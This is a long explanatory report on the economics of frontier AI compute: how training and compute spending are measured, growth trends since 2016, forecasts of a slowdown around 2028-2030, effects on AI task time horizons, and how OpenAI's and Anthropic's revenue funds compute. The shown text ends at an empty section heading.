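# How spending on frontier AI compute could keep rising into the 2030s: revenue, government funding and better hardware

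## How frontier compute spending is measured and how fast it has grown

Frontier AI models, the large neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by processing enormous amounts of data on specialised chips that work together for weeks or months. Their developers rent or buy hundreds of thousands of these chips, and computing power ("compute") can become their largest expense. Compute made up about 70% of 2025 spending at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, according to figures that Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, drew from press reports.

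Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Most projections show this growth slowing sometime between 2028 and 2030, because spending that kept multiplying at such rates would exceed what the companies, then the supply chain, and eventually the whole economy could support. Spending could still exceed those projections if AI revenue attracts enough capital, if governments pay for training runs, or if better hardware makes each dollar of compute worth more. Judging these possibilities requires care because public discussion regularly mixes up four different quantities.

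### Four quantities behind the headlines

The cost of a frontier training run, which produces one of the most compute-intensive AI models of its time, depends on how it is measured. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that buying the whole cluster of chips used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $800 million. Their estimate of the amortised cost, which covers only electricity and the value the cluster lost during the run, was $40 million. They assumed that a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year as better ones appear, so a run of a few months uses up only a small part of the purchase price. Estimates based on public cloud rental rates are, on average, about twice as high as amortised costs. All these figures cover only the final run. Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model takes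 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run when experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning are included, and staff costs are extra.

Compute spending is what a developer pays in a year to rent or own capacity for all its research, training, and inference (running finished models for users). Epoch AI (2026) reports one such annual figure, OpenAI's commitment of roughly $50 billion for 2026. Anthropic's $895.4 billion is instead the total of its commitments over many years, of which only $70 billion falls due within 12 months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

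Industry capital expenditure (capex) is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Most of it appears in the accounts of the hyperscalers, the few companies that own the largest cloud data centres. The commonly cited totals above $700 billion for 2026 cover four of them, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. Adding this capex to developers' compute spending counts the same chips twice, because owners recover the cost of the chips through the rent developers pay. Capex is also an imprecise measure of AI spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which draws on the companies' results, reports that Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion capex in the third quarter of 2026. Meta will lease data centres in Louisiana and Texas in which it holds only a 20% share, so it will pay most of their expected $41 billion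 cost as rent rather than as a purchase.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, not the money spent on them. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), while a chip's speed is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). By Epoch AI's count, the largest known value is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. The term usually covers only the final training run, so a developer can spend much more on research while the training compute of its next model falls. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI did this with GPT-5, which used less training compute than GPT-4.5 even though OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

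### From dollars to FLOP

One identity connects the money to the arithmetic:

training compute = yearly compute spending × share used for the run × compute per dollar × utilisation

Compute per dollar is the number of operations that a dollar's worth of chip time would deliver at full theoretical speed. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed a real run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) assume 40% utilisation in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. For a developer that owns its hardware, spending has to be counted as the yearly cost of that hardware, not its purchase price.

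Take a developer that spends $10 billion a year on compute and puts 5% of it, or $500 million, into one run. Suppose it rents Nvidia's H100 at $2 an hour, a round number chosen for illustration. (The H100 also serves as the unit for adding up different chips, in "H100-equivalents".) An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. An hour therefore delivers 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, and a dollar buys half of that:

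$10 billion × 0.05 × 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar × 0.4 = 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is a little less than Grok 4.

The terms multiply, so their growth factors do too. If spending doubles each year and price-performance (computing speed per dollar of hardware) improves by 1.3x, training compute grows by 2 × 1.3 = 2.6x a year, provided the share and the utilisation stay constant. After five years, spending is up 32-fold and training compute about 119-fold. Raising the share from 5% to 10% also doubles training compute, but only once. Neither the share nor the utilisation can exceed 100%, so over a decade nearly all the growth must come from spending and price-performance.

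### What a gigawatt costs

Developers and hyperscalers now describe data centres by their power capacity, and one gigawatt has become a standard size. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, and that servers make up 60% of the total cost of ownership.

To compare purchases with running costs, Epoch AI's cost model converts each purchase into a yearly charge that repays it, with a return on the capital, over its useful life. The yearly charge is 24% of the price for servers and networking and 13% for the facility. On this basis, the whole site costs $8.5 billion a year, of which servers account for about $5.1 billion. Those rates imply that roughly $24 billion of the $38 billion goes on servers and networking and $14 billion on the building and its electrical works. Alphabet reports almost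 the same split, with about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure going to servers and networking equipment in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fitzgerald.

Electricity costs about $0.6 billion a year, or 7% of the total. The model assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average load of 71% and an overhead of 14% for cooling and power conversion. The useful life of the chips matters far more. The site costs about $13 billion a year if they last three years and $7 billion if they last seven. Any yearly cost given for AI infrastructure therefore depends on an assumed chip life, even if that assumption is unstated.

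The model describes a hypothetical site that runs on grid power and uses one type of Nvidia server, but its costs are fairly close to those of a real site. The New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic and which Epoch AI lists as the largest known, has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity, $35 billion in capital costs and the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. That is $50,000 per H100-equivalent. At the model's ratio of yearly to up-front cost, an H100-equivalent in constant use costs the owner about $1.30 an hour. This is less than the $2 in the example above, which leaves the owner some room for a margin when renting it out.

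### The record since 2016

Cottier and colleagues fitted a trend to 41 models that each ranked among the ten most compute-intensive at release. They found that the amortised cost of a training run had grown 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. If costs kept growing at that pace from GPT-4's $40 million, a frontier training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

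The limited evidence since then fits the 2.4x trend. At $2 an hour and 40% utilisation, the training compute for Grok 4, released in July 2025, would cost about $700 million. The trend gives around $300 million for a model released that month, or about $600 million after doubling to allow for rental prices. Cottier and colleagues mention that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had expected training runs costing close to a billion dollars in 2024. That looks early, at least for OpenAI, because Epoch AI later estimated that the final training runs for all the company's releases of that period cost about $500 million in total.

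Pilz and colleagues studied supercomputers rather than training runs. In data on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, they found that the leading systems' hardware cost grew 1.9x a year, their power requirement 2.0x and their performance 2.5x. The performance growth came equally from using more chips and using faster chips, each contributing 1.6x a year. The largest system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, hardware worth an estimated $7 billion and a power requirement of about 300 megawatts. The dataset covers only 10–20% of existing capacity, and the cost estimates could be off by a factor of three, so the growth rates are more reliable than the figures for any single machine.

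The cost of training runs grew 2.4x a year, while the cost of the machines grew 1.9x a year. Pilz and colleagues offer two reasons for the gap. Training runs have lengthened by 1.4x a year, so each one uses up more of the machine's life, and this could account for the whole gap. Their other reason, rising staff costs, cannot explain it because the 2.4x figure includes only hardware and energy.

Training compute has grown faster than either, at about 5x a year since 2020 for frontier language models (Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x). This is partly because training runs have become longer and partly because developers moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and some 8-bit ones, which chips process faster. The performance of the leading company-owned systems grew 3.0x a year, measured in the fastest number format each system supports. Multiplying this by 1.4x for longer runs gives 4.2x,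 the growth in training compute that Pilz and colleagues cite for 2018 to 2024.

Training runs cannot keep lengthening by 40% a year, and the number formats used in training have few bits left to cut, so neither source of compute growth can continue for long. If price-performance improves by 1.3x a year and the other terms stay fixed, spending would have to grow by about 3.8x a year to keep training compute growing by 5x a year.

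### Where spending stands in late 2026

Anthropic's compute spending is growing at about that rate, 4x a year, and OpenAI's somewhat more slowly, at 3x, according to Epoch AI's estimate of 18 November 2026.

Anthropic's compute spending is now fairly well documented because of the filing for its stock-market listing. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports from the amended filing that the expense for the first nine months was $14.4 billion, or 329%, higher than a year earlier. These figures imply spending of about $18.8 billion for the nine months and $9.8 billion for the third quarter, in line with Epoch AI's figure. The third-quarter figure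 is equivalent to close to $40 billion a year. Spending for calendar 2026 will be lower, at about $29 billion if the fourth quarter only matches the third, compared with about $6.8 billion in 2025.

OpenAI's numbers are less certain because its filing is confidential. At 3x growth, the $50 billion for 2026 would imply about $17 billion for 2025. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI owned hardly any hardware in 2024, so its cloud bill was its entire compute spending.

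The hyperscalers' capex is larger and grows more slowly. Fitzgerald's tally for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft exceeds $210 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. His comparisons imply about $114 billion for the third quarter of 2025 and $250 billion for all of 2024. The companies' own guidance for 2026 adds up to $720–740 billion: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Alphabet, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. That would be growth of about 1.7x a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which measures hyperscaler capex separately, gives $140.6 billion for the fourth quarter of 2025 and $156.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026.

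| Quantity | Growth per year | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised cost of a frontier training run | 2.4x | 2016–2023 | Cottier and colleagues |
| Hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers | 1.9x | 2019–2025 | Pilz and colleagues |
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5x | since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4x | 2023–2026 | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3x | to 2026 | Epoch AI |
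| Capex of four hyperscalers | 1.7x | 2024–2026 | Calculated from Fitzgerald |

Leading AI developers can increase their compute faster than the industry produces it only because they started with a small share of the total. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and the computing power of all AI chips sold has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Epoch AI points out that as the leading developers' share rises, their growth will depend more directly on how fast the industry can produce compute.

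### What outsiders cannot see

The largest gap in the record concerns the closed models of 2026. That September, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4, which was more than a year old. The spending figures leave a wide range of possible sizes for a single run. By the identity, at the rental price and utilisation in the example above, a run would use about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP if OpenAI spent 2% of its $50 billion on it, and 3.6 × 10²⁷ if it spent 10%. Extending Grok 4's figure at 5x a year to late 2026 gives roughly 4 × 10²⁷, just above that range, but this only extrapolates a trend.

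The share used for the run is the least certain term. The best estimate covers only one company in one year. In 2024, about 10% of OpenAI's research compute went to the final runs of released models, and that 10% was spread over several models. Tom's Hardware calculates from Anthropic's filing that at least $5.9 billion of the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026, or 66%, went to training, research and internal use, but Anthropic runs all its capacity as one pool and does not disclose the split between research and training. Google and Meta disclose even less, since their AI laboratories share chips with cloud customers and other products. Epoch AI's estimate of Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 ranges from around 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

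## The baseline projections and why most of them assume a slowdown

Some forecasters project a slowdown because they cap spending at a share of national income. Others extend the trend until it reaches a sum they doubt anyone would pay, and assume growth slows there.

### Ceilings tied to GDP

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published the best-known early forecast in 2020. Her "biological anchors" model estimated when developers would be able to afford enough compute to train AI that transforms the economy. It based the amount of compute needed on quantities such as the computation done by a human brain. Willingness to spend was one of its main inputs. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra assumed that a final training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that the cost would double about every two years until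 2040, which is growth of 1.4x a year.

Cotra got this pace by working backwards from 2040. The leading technology companies each held $50–100 billion in cash and had a market value about ten times that, and she thought they could borrow up to half of their market value. One of them could therefore put hundreds of billions of dollars into a project to build a transformative model. The project would cost 2 to 10 times as much as the compute for the final run, which left about $100 billion for that run. In her projection, spending grows more slowly after 2040 until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, then grows with that economy at 3% a year. For the United States today, 1% of GDP is about $300 billion. She based the 1% on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

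Other forecasters expected far less. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included 80 "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and their forecasts implied that this cost would double only every 8.4 years. Some of them argued that the recent increases could not last.

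Lennart Heim, who then led work on compute at the Centre for the Governance of AI, used GDP to show that the trend must break. In 2023 he warned that the hardware cost of training one frontier model could in theory exceed US GDP around the mid-2030s, according to Fortune (2024). He added that a developer would need "quite good" capabilities to justify spending even 1% of GDP on a training run. The date depends heavily on the growth rate. xAI's Colossus had $7 billion of hardware in March 2025, when the US economy was about $30 trillion. If the economy grows 5% a year and hardware cost grows 2.4x a year from those levels, hardware cost passes GDP in 2035. If hardware cost grows 1.9x a year, the rate Pilz and colleagues measured for leading supercomputers, it passes GDP in 2039.

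World Commerce Review's *The tension between AI and productivity* makes a similar calculation for training costs. If costs grow 2.4x to 2.6x a year from those of the largest models of late 2023, a single model would cost $60 billion in 2030 and nearly $6 trillion in 2035, a figure the article dismisses as implausible. *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning*, which used data up to July 2022, projected slower growth, with costs reaching $233 billion in 2040 and a 90% interval for that date of 2033 to 2062.

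### Projections that bend around 2030

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives three scenarios for the cost of the largest training cluster, measured as the purchase price of its chips, servers and networking. In the median scenario, the cost keeps growing at its historical rate of about 3x a year until it reaches $200 billion in 2030. Growth then falls to 20% a year because the supply of power and chips cannot keep up. In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints, developers finish the clusters already under construction, and spending levels off at $30 billion. In the aggressive scenario, investors become convinced that AI will soon automate much of the economy, and the largest cluster costs $1 trillion by 2030, after which growth slows to 30% a year.

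Epoch AI started with higher figures, about $300 billion for the median and $2 trillion for the aggressive scenario, but lowered them after adding up the power that all training runs together would need. Even after the cut, the aggressive scenario requires 700 gigawatts for training in 2030 and up to $13 trillion of hardware. Projections of power use by all AI worldwide that year centred on about 100 gigawatts. Epoch AI considered the aggressive scenario plausible but unlikely.

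Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, is the main forecast that does not include a slowdown, although it stops at 2030. It projects that training costs will grow 2–3x a year until then and that the largest cluster will cost about $200 billion. The amortised cost of developing any one model would be much lower, in the billions. Epoch AI expects this trend to hold until 2030 mainly because the spending plans of developers and chipmakers already cover the clusters of 2028. The trend could still fail if capabilities stalled, because companies might then serve existing models cheaply instead of paying for larger training runs.

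Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) compares the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the one that OpenAI and its partners planned for Abilene, Texas, in 2026. Computing speed would rise 160-fold in four years, or 3.55x a year. Most of this comes from spending, which grows 2.35x a year, and better hardware adds about 1.4x. If spending kept growing at that rate, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov calls borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which would probably require AI to have become much more capable by then. Once budgets stop growing, compute grows only as fast as hardware improves, and repeating the 2,000-fold increase expected between 2022 and 2028 would take until about 2050.

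Readers who commented on the post expected a milder slowdown. One argued that Nvidia's profit margins would mostly disappear, making data centres 30–60% cheaper. Nesov replied that even a 60% saving would bring the 2050 date forward by less than three years, because it can happen only once. Another reader modelled chip production and chip performance separately and estimated growth of about 1.56x a year after the slowdown, instead of 1.4x. The same 2,000-fold increase would then take 17 years, which is still nearly three times as long as the first one.

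OpenAI's own plan also has compute growth slowing at about the same time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) plots the company's spending forecasts to 2030, which the technology news site The Information reported in September 2025. In these forecasts, compute grows at close to its 2018–2025 rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The Information's headline put the computing bill at $350 billion. If OpenAI tripled its spending every year from $50 billion in 2026, it would spend more than that in 2028 alone.

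| Forecast | Date | Quantity | Growth per year | When and why it slows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, from Hadshar | 2020 | One training run: $1 billion in 2025, about $100 billion in 2040 | 1.4x | After 2040, towards a cap of 1% of the largest economy's GDP |
| Superforecasters, from Hadshar | 2022 | One training run: $35 million in 2024 | 1.09x | Slow from the start; recent increases seen as unsustainable |
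| Heim, from Fortune | 2023 | Hardware to train one model: more than US GDP around the mid-2030s | Past trend | Before that point, because nobody could pay |
| World Commerce Review | Costs to 2023 | One model: $60 billion in 2030, nearly $6 trillion in 2035 | 2.4–2.6x | Before 2035; the sum is implausible |
| Nesov | 2025 | One training system: $140 billion in 2028 | 2.35x | After 2028, when funding stops growing |
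| Epoch AI, conservative | 2025 | Largest cluster: $30 billion in 2030 | Little after current projects | Within a few years, through disappointing progress |
| Epoch AI, median | 2025 | Largest cluster: $200 billion in 2030 | 3x | 2030, to 1.2x; power and chip supply |
| Epoch AI, aggressive | 2025 | Largest cluster: $1 trillion in 2030 | Above 3x | 2030, to 1.3x; power |
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | 2025 | Largest cluster: about $200 billion in 2030 | 2–3x | No slowdown before 2030 |
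| OpenAI, from Whitfill and colleagues | 2025 | OpenAI's compute spending | Near the past trend | Around 2028, in the company's own plan |

### How the older forecasts have fared

Most of the forecasts that can already be checked were too low, and the superforecasters' were the furthest off. GPT-4's amortised cost, which Cottier and colleagues put at $40 million, had already exceeded the superforecasters' figure for 2024 when the tournament ended, though OpenAI had not yet released the model. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was $100 million and their 95th-percentile forecast was $250 million, according to a reader's comment on Hadshar's *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*. Renting the training compute for Grok 4 would have cost about $700 million in 2025.

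Cotra's forecasts were too high at first. She expected a $20 million training run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021, but GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020, cost about $4.6 million. In 2022, after technology shares had fallen, she lowered her odds of a billion-dollar run by 2025. Grok 4's training cost came within a factor of 1.5 of $1 billion. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, rates her as "pretty close" on willingness to spend. It attributes her late date for transformative AI mainly to her low estimate of algorithmic progress, the gains from better training methods. She estimated 30% a year, and the later estimate was 200%.

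This verdict on her forecast is fair for the level of spending in 2025 but too favorable about the growth she expected afterwards. If training costs keep growing 2.4x a year from Grok 4's $700 million, a training run will cost $100 billion in early 2031, nine years earlier than she forecast.

Forecasts for the whole industry were also low. The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2024) thought the worldwide cost of AI hardware could exceed $1 trillion by the mid-2030s. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend almost three-quarters of that on capex in 2026 alone, though not all of it on AI hardware. At recent growth, they would spend $1.2 trillion in 2027. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The AI Bubble and the U.S. Economy* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that AI needs about $3 trillion of capital by 2028. That estimate also looks low, because the same four companies would spend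 $2.2 trillion from 2026 to 2028 even if their capex did not grow, and about $4 trillion if it kept growing 1.7x a year.

Epoch AI's conservative scenario, in which the hardware for the largest cluster of 2030 costs $30 billion, is already close to being overtaken. Servers and networking account for about $22 billion of the cost of Amazon's New Carlisle site, assuming the usual split between hardware and other costs. To reach the median scenario's $200 billion by mid-2030, the hardware cost of the largest cluster has to grow 1.9x a year from now, the same rate that Pilz and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025. The aggressive scenario requires growth of 3x a year.

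The worst forecasting errors seem to come from the choice of starting point. Hadshar notes that the low forecasters in the tournament applied a modest multiplier to current costs, while the high ones asked what companies or national megaprojects could afford and assumed spending would quickly reach that level. The second method did better, but it depends on spending still being below what they could afford, and that gap is much smaller now than in 2022.

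### When capex would pass 5% of world output

How much room is left is a matter of compound growth. Suppose that yearly AI capex reaches $1 trillion in 2027, which is 1.4x what the four hyperscalers plan for 2026. Suppose also that gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, is $125 trillion in 2027 and grows 5% a year in current dollars. AI capex then starts at 0.8% of world output. To reach 5% it has to grow 6.25 times as much as the economy:

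years to reach 5% = ln(6.25) / ln(capex growth / 1.05)

| Capex growth per year | Capex in 2030 | Share of world output in 2030 | First year above 5% | Share in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | $2.2 trillion | 1.5% | 2036 | 4.4% |
| 1.7x | $4.9 trillion | 3.4% | 2031 | 38% |
| 2x | $8.0 trillion | 5.5% | 2030 | 139% |

If capex grows 1.7x a year, the hyperscalers' pace since 2024, it passes 5% of world output in 2031. At 2x a year, it passes 5% in 2030 and exceeds total world output in 2035, which is impossible. Only the 1.3x path, which matches the growth rate in Epoch AI's aggressive scenario after 2030, still looks like an ordinary investment boom in the mid-2030s.

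These three dates stay the same for any gross world product between $115 trillion and $135 trillion. Doubling the starting level of capex in 2027 would bring the 5% mark forward by about three years at 1.3x growth, but by less than a year and a half at 1.7x.

No economic law limits capex to 5% of world output, but that is a very large share for one kind of equipment, about twenty times what Cotra's cap would allow for a single training run. The world could afford it if AI made output grow by more than 5% a year, because the returns would then justify the investment. Without such growth, capex can keep growing at its present rate for perhaps four or five years after 2026. Forecasters who expect a slowdown between 2028 and 2030 are therefore only slightly early by this measure, and the long lead times for new capacity could make them right.

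### What a slowdown would do to AI progress

Whether spending follows or exceeds these projections matters because AI capabilities have grown along with compute. Whitfill and colleagues tried to quantify this relationship using the "time horizon", a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of the software tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that an AI agent completes with a given reliability. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months.

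Their model starts from two equations. The first makes the time horizon Y a function of training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms A:

Y = F(A × C)

The second describes research. Better algorithms come from experiments, which use an amount of compute E, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help and β how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate can stay constant only if the top and the bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so in the long run:

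growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If developers also keep the split between training and experiments fixed, both kinds of compute grow at the same rate as total research compute. Combining the equations then gives:

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

The remaining term, ε, is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective training compute rises by 1%. Since the time horizon and research compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues infer that ε is constant. If so, the exponential growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of compute. Halving compute's exponential growth rate, for example from 4x a year to 2x, would lengthen the time horizon's doubling time from seven months to fourteen. Under Nesov's slowdown, from 3.55x a year to 1.4x, it would lengthen to more than two years.

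Comparing models that differ in compute but not in algorithms can test whether ε is constant. Whitfill and colleagues used two such families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. If it is constant, time horizon should rise with training compute in a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope in both families. A single slope fitted to all 30 data points explained most of the variation within each family and benchmark, with an R² of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Correcting for models with too much or too little training data for their size raised this to 0.949. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long.

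This support is modest because there are only two families, most of the time horizons are inferred from other benchmarks, and the line flattens somewhat at the top. Allowing for this flattening increased the delay that slowdowns in compute would cause in reaching week-long tasks from two years to seven.

They then ran the model with OpenAI's spending plan. If compute kept growing on its past trend, AI agents would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2029, but the growth OpenAI planned would delay this to 2033. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because more of the progress has to happen after compute growth has slowed.

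The result depends on a large assumption, that experimental compute is the only input to research. More or better researchers, human or artificial, therefore do not speed up algorithmic progress in the model. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of hardware. Whitfill and colleagues also tested a version with human researchers as a second input. In that version, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of the time horizon by 45% instead of 50%. But it counts only human staff, whose numbers grow slowly. AI systems doing research could multiply much faster, in which case a slowdown in spending would matter less.

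The time horizon has grown faster since. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Compute growth does not seem to have sped up as well, since spending at OpenAI and Anthropic is rising only about fast enough to keep training compute on its earlier trend. The ratio of time-horizon growth to compute growth, which the forecast assumes is fixed, has therefore risen. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* dates the change to 2024 and links it to models that use more computation while answering. The old ratio may return if this was a one-off gain. If the faster growth lasts, a compute slowdown would still lengthen the doubling time, but from a shorter starting point.

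Either way, 2033 now looks too late for month-long tasks. In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, although it considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16. Agents would reach that length in mid-2027 if the time horizon doubles every 131 days, or in early 2028 at the old pace of seven months per doubling. Both dates come before most of these forecasts have compute growth starting to slow. Year-long tasks would follow in late 2028 or in 2030, and a slowdown in spending could still delay them by years.

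## How AI revenue pays for compute

Most forecasts of a slowdown around 2028 assume that at some point nobody will fund a larger training system. Whether that happens depends above all on how much customers pay for AI. Investors and lenders can cover several years of losses, but only because they expect AI revenue to repay them.

### From a better model to a larger compute budget

*An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, the revenue pays for more compute, and the compute produces better AI. The loop can break at any stage, and several stages came under strain in 2026.

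For AI revenue to pay for more compute, a developer first needs a model that customers will pay more for than they paid for the last one. Coding agents, AI programs that do software work largely on their own, may have crossed such a threshold around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, according to You and Bye. Anthropic's revenue then more than tripled within a quarter. Revenue can also stall when a new model disappoints. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September 2026, then stopped growing for two months. People familiar with the matter blamed this largely on the weak debut of a later model, GPT-6.2, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.

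The new revenue first has to cover the cost of inference. Every answer uses chip time, so an AI product costs more to run with each new customer. Revenue will fall short if the prices customers pay drop faster than the cost of answering them, or if the developer runs out of cheap capacity. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices. Its revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72, according to Sacra, an investor research site.

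The money left over and the growth a developer expects determine how much compute it can order for later years. Expected growth matters more than the current margin because developers often must buy capacity before they know demand. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars*, Amodei sees "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, which would bankrupt Anthropic if demand fell short. Buying too little drives customers away. When Anthropic capped usage at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits.

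Developers' spending commitments show how much growth they expect. Anthropic's $895.4 billion of commitments equals eleven years of revenue at its October 2026 rate. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion of compute by the end of the decade, or fifteen years of revenue at its November rate. To bring in $750 billion in total from 2027 to 2030, OpenAI would need to grow its annual revenue about 1.75x every year, and spending all of that on compute would leave nothing for salaries or other expenses.

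Finally, the developer has to put enough of the new compute into training. Customers and researchers compete for the same chips. Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to save money, according to Axios, but a company whose customers use all its new capacity has little left to train the next model. The training also has to produce a model that enough customers will pay extra for, and even a much larger training run may not do that.

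### Revenue since 2023

Some revenue figures are better sourced than others. OpenAI's leaked audited accounts for 2025, which the Financial Times verified, show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic stated its 2026 revenue in its filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). OpenAI's latest figures come from unnamed people cited in Hindustan Times and in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Figures for earlier years come mainly from compilations of press reports and company statements, such as Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) and InterCapital's *Meet the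 father of Claude* (2026).

Many of these figures are run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A run rate exceeds actual yearly revenue when a company is growing. Companies also calculate run rates differently; OpenAI, for example, adds the revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage.

| Company | Period | Revenue | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
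| OpenAI | End of 2023 | $2 billion run rate | Compiled reports | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI | Start of 2025 | About $5.5 billion run rate | Compiled reports | Calculated from You and Bye |
| OpenAI | 2025 | $13.07 billion | Audited, leaked | Cape Fear Advisors |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | Over $40 billion run rate | Compiled reports | You and Bye |
| OpenAI | Third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | Unnamed source | The Straits Times |
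| OpenAI | End of November 2026 | $50 billion run rate | Unnamed sources | Hindustan Times |
| Anthropic | January 2024 | $87 million run rate | Compiled reports | InterCapital |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 | $1 billion run rate | Compiled reports | InterCapital |
| Anthropic | End of 2025 | $9 billion run rate | Compiled reports | InterCapital |
| Anthropic | Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | Company-stated | Financial Express |
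| Anthropic | Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | Company-stated | Financial Express |
| Anthropic | 31 October 2026 | $81 billion run rate | Company-stated | Khaleej Times |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues are not fully comparable. When customers buy through a cloud platform, Anthropic books the full price and OpenAI books only the share it receives, so Anthropic's revenue looks larger than it would under OpenAI's method. Some of the booked revenue also goes to partners. OpenAI owes Microsoft 20% of its revenue through 2030, and Anthropic shares revenue with Amazon and Google, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits 80 billion*.

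Adding the two companies' revenue together removes the effect of one taking customers from the other. By You and Bye's count, their combined run rate rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August 2026. It grew 3.1x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025, and grew at an annual pace of 7.5x in 2026. The companies had expected much less. The Information reported an earlier, "optimistic" projection of $85 billion in combined revenue for 2027.

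Growth has slowed since August. Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion and OpenAI's of $50 billion add up to $131 billion, 25% more than in August. That is a pace of roughly 2.4x to 2.9x a year, slower than in 2024 or 2025. Three months is a short period, and the monthly figures are erratic. Anthropic's run rate rose by about $6 billion in August and September together, then by $10 billion in October.

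### Revenue against compute spending

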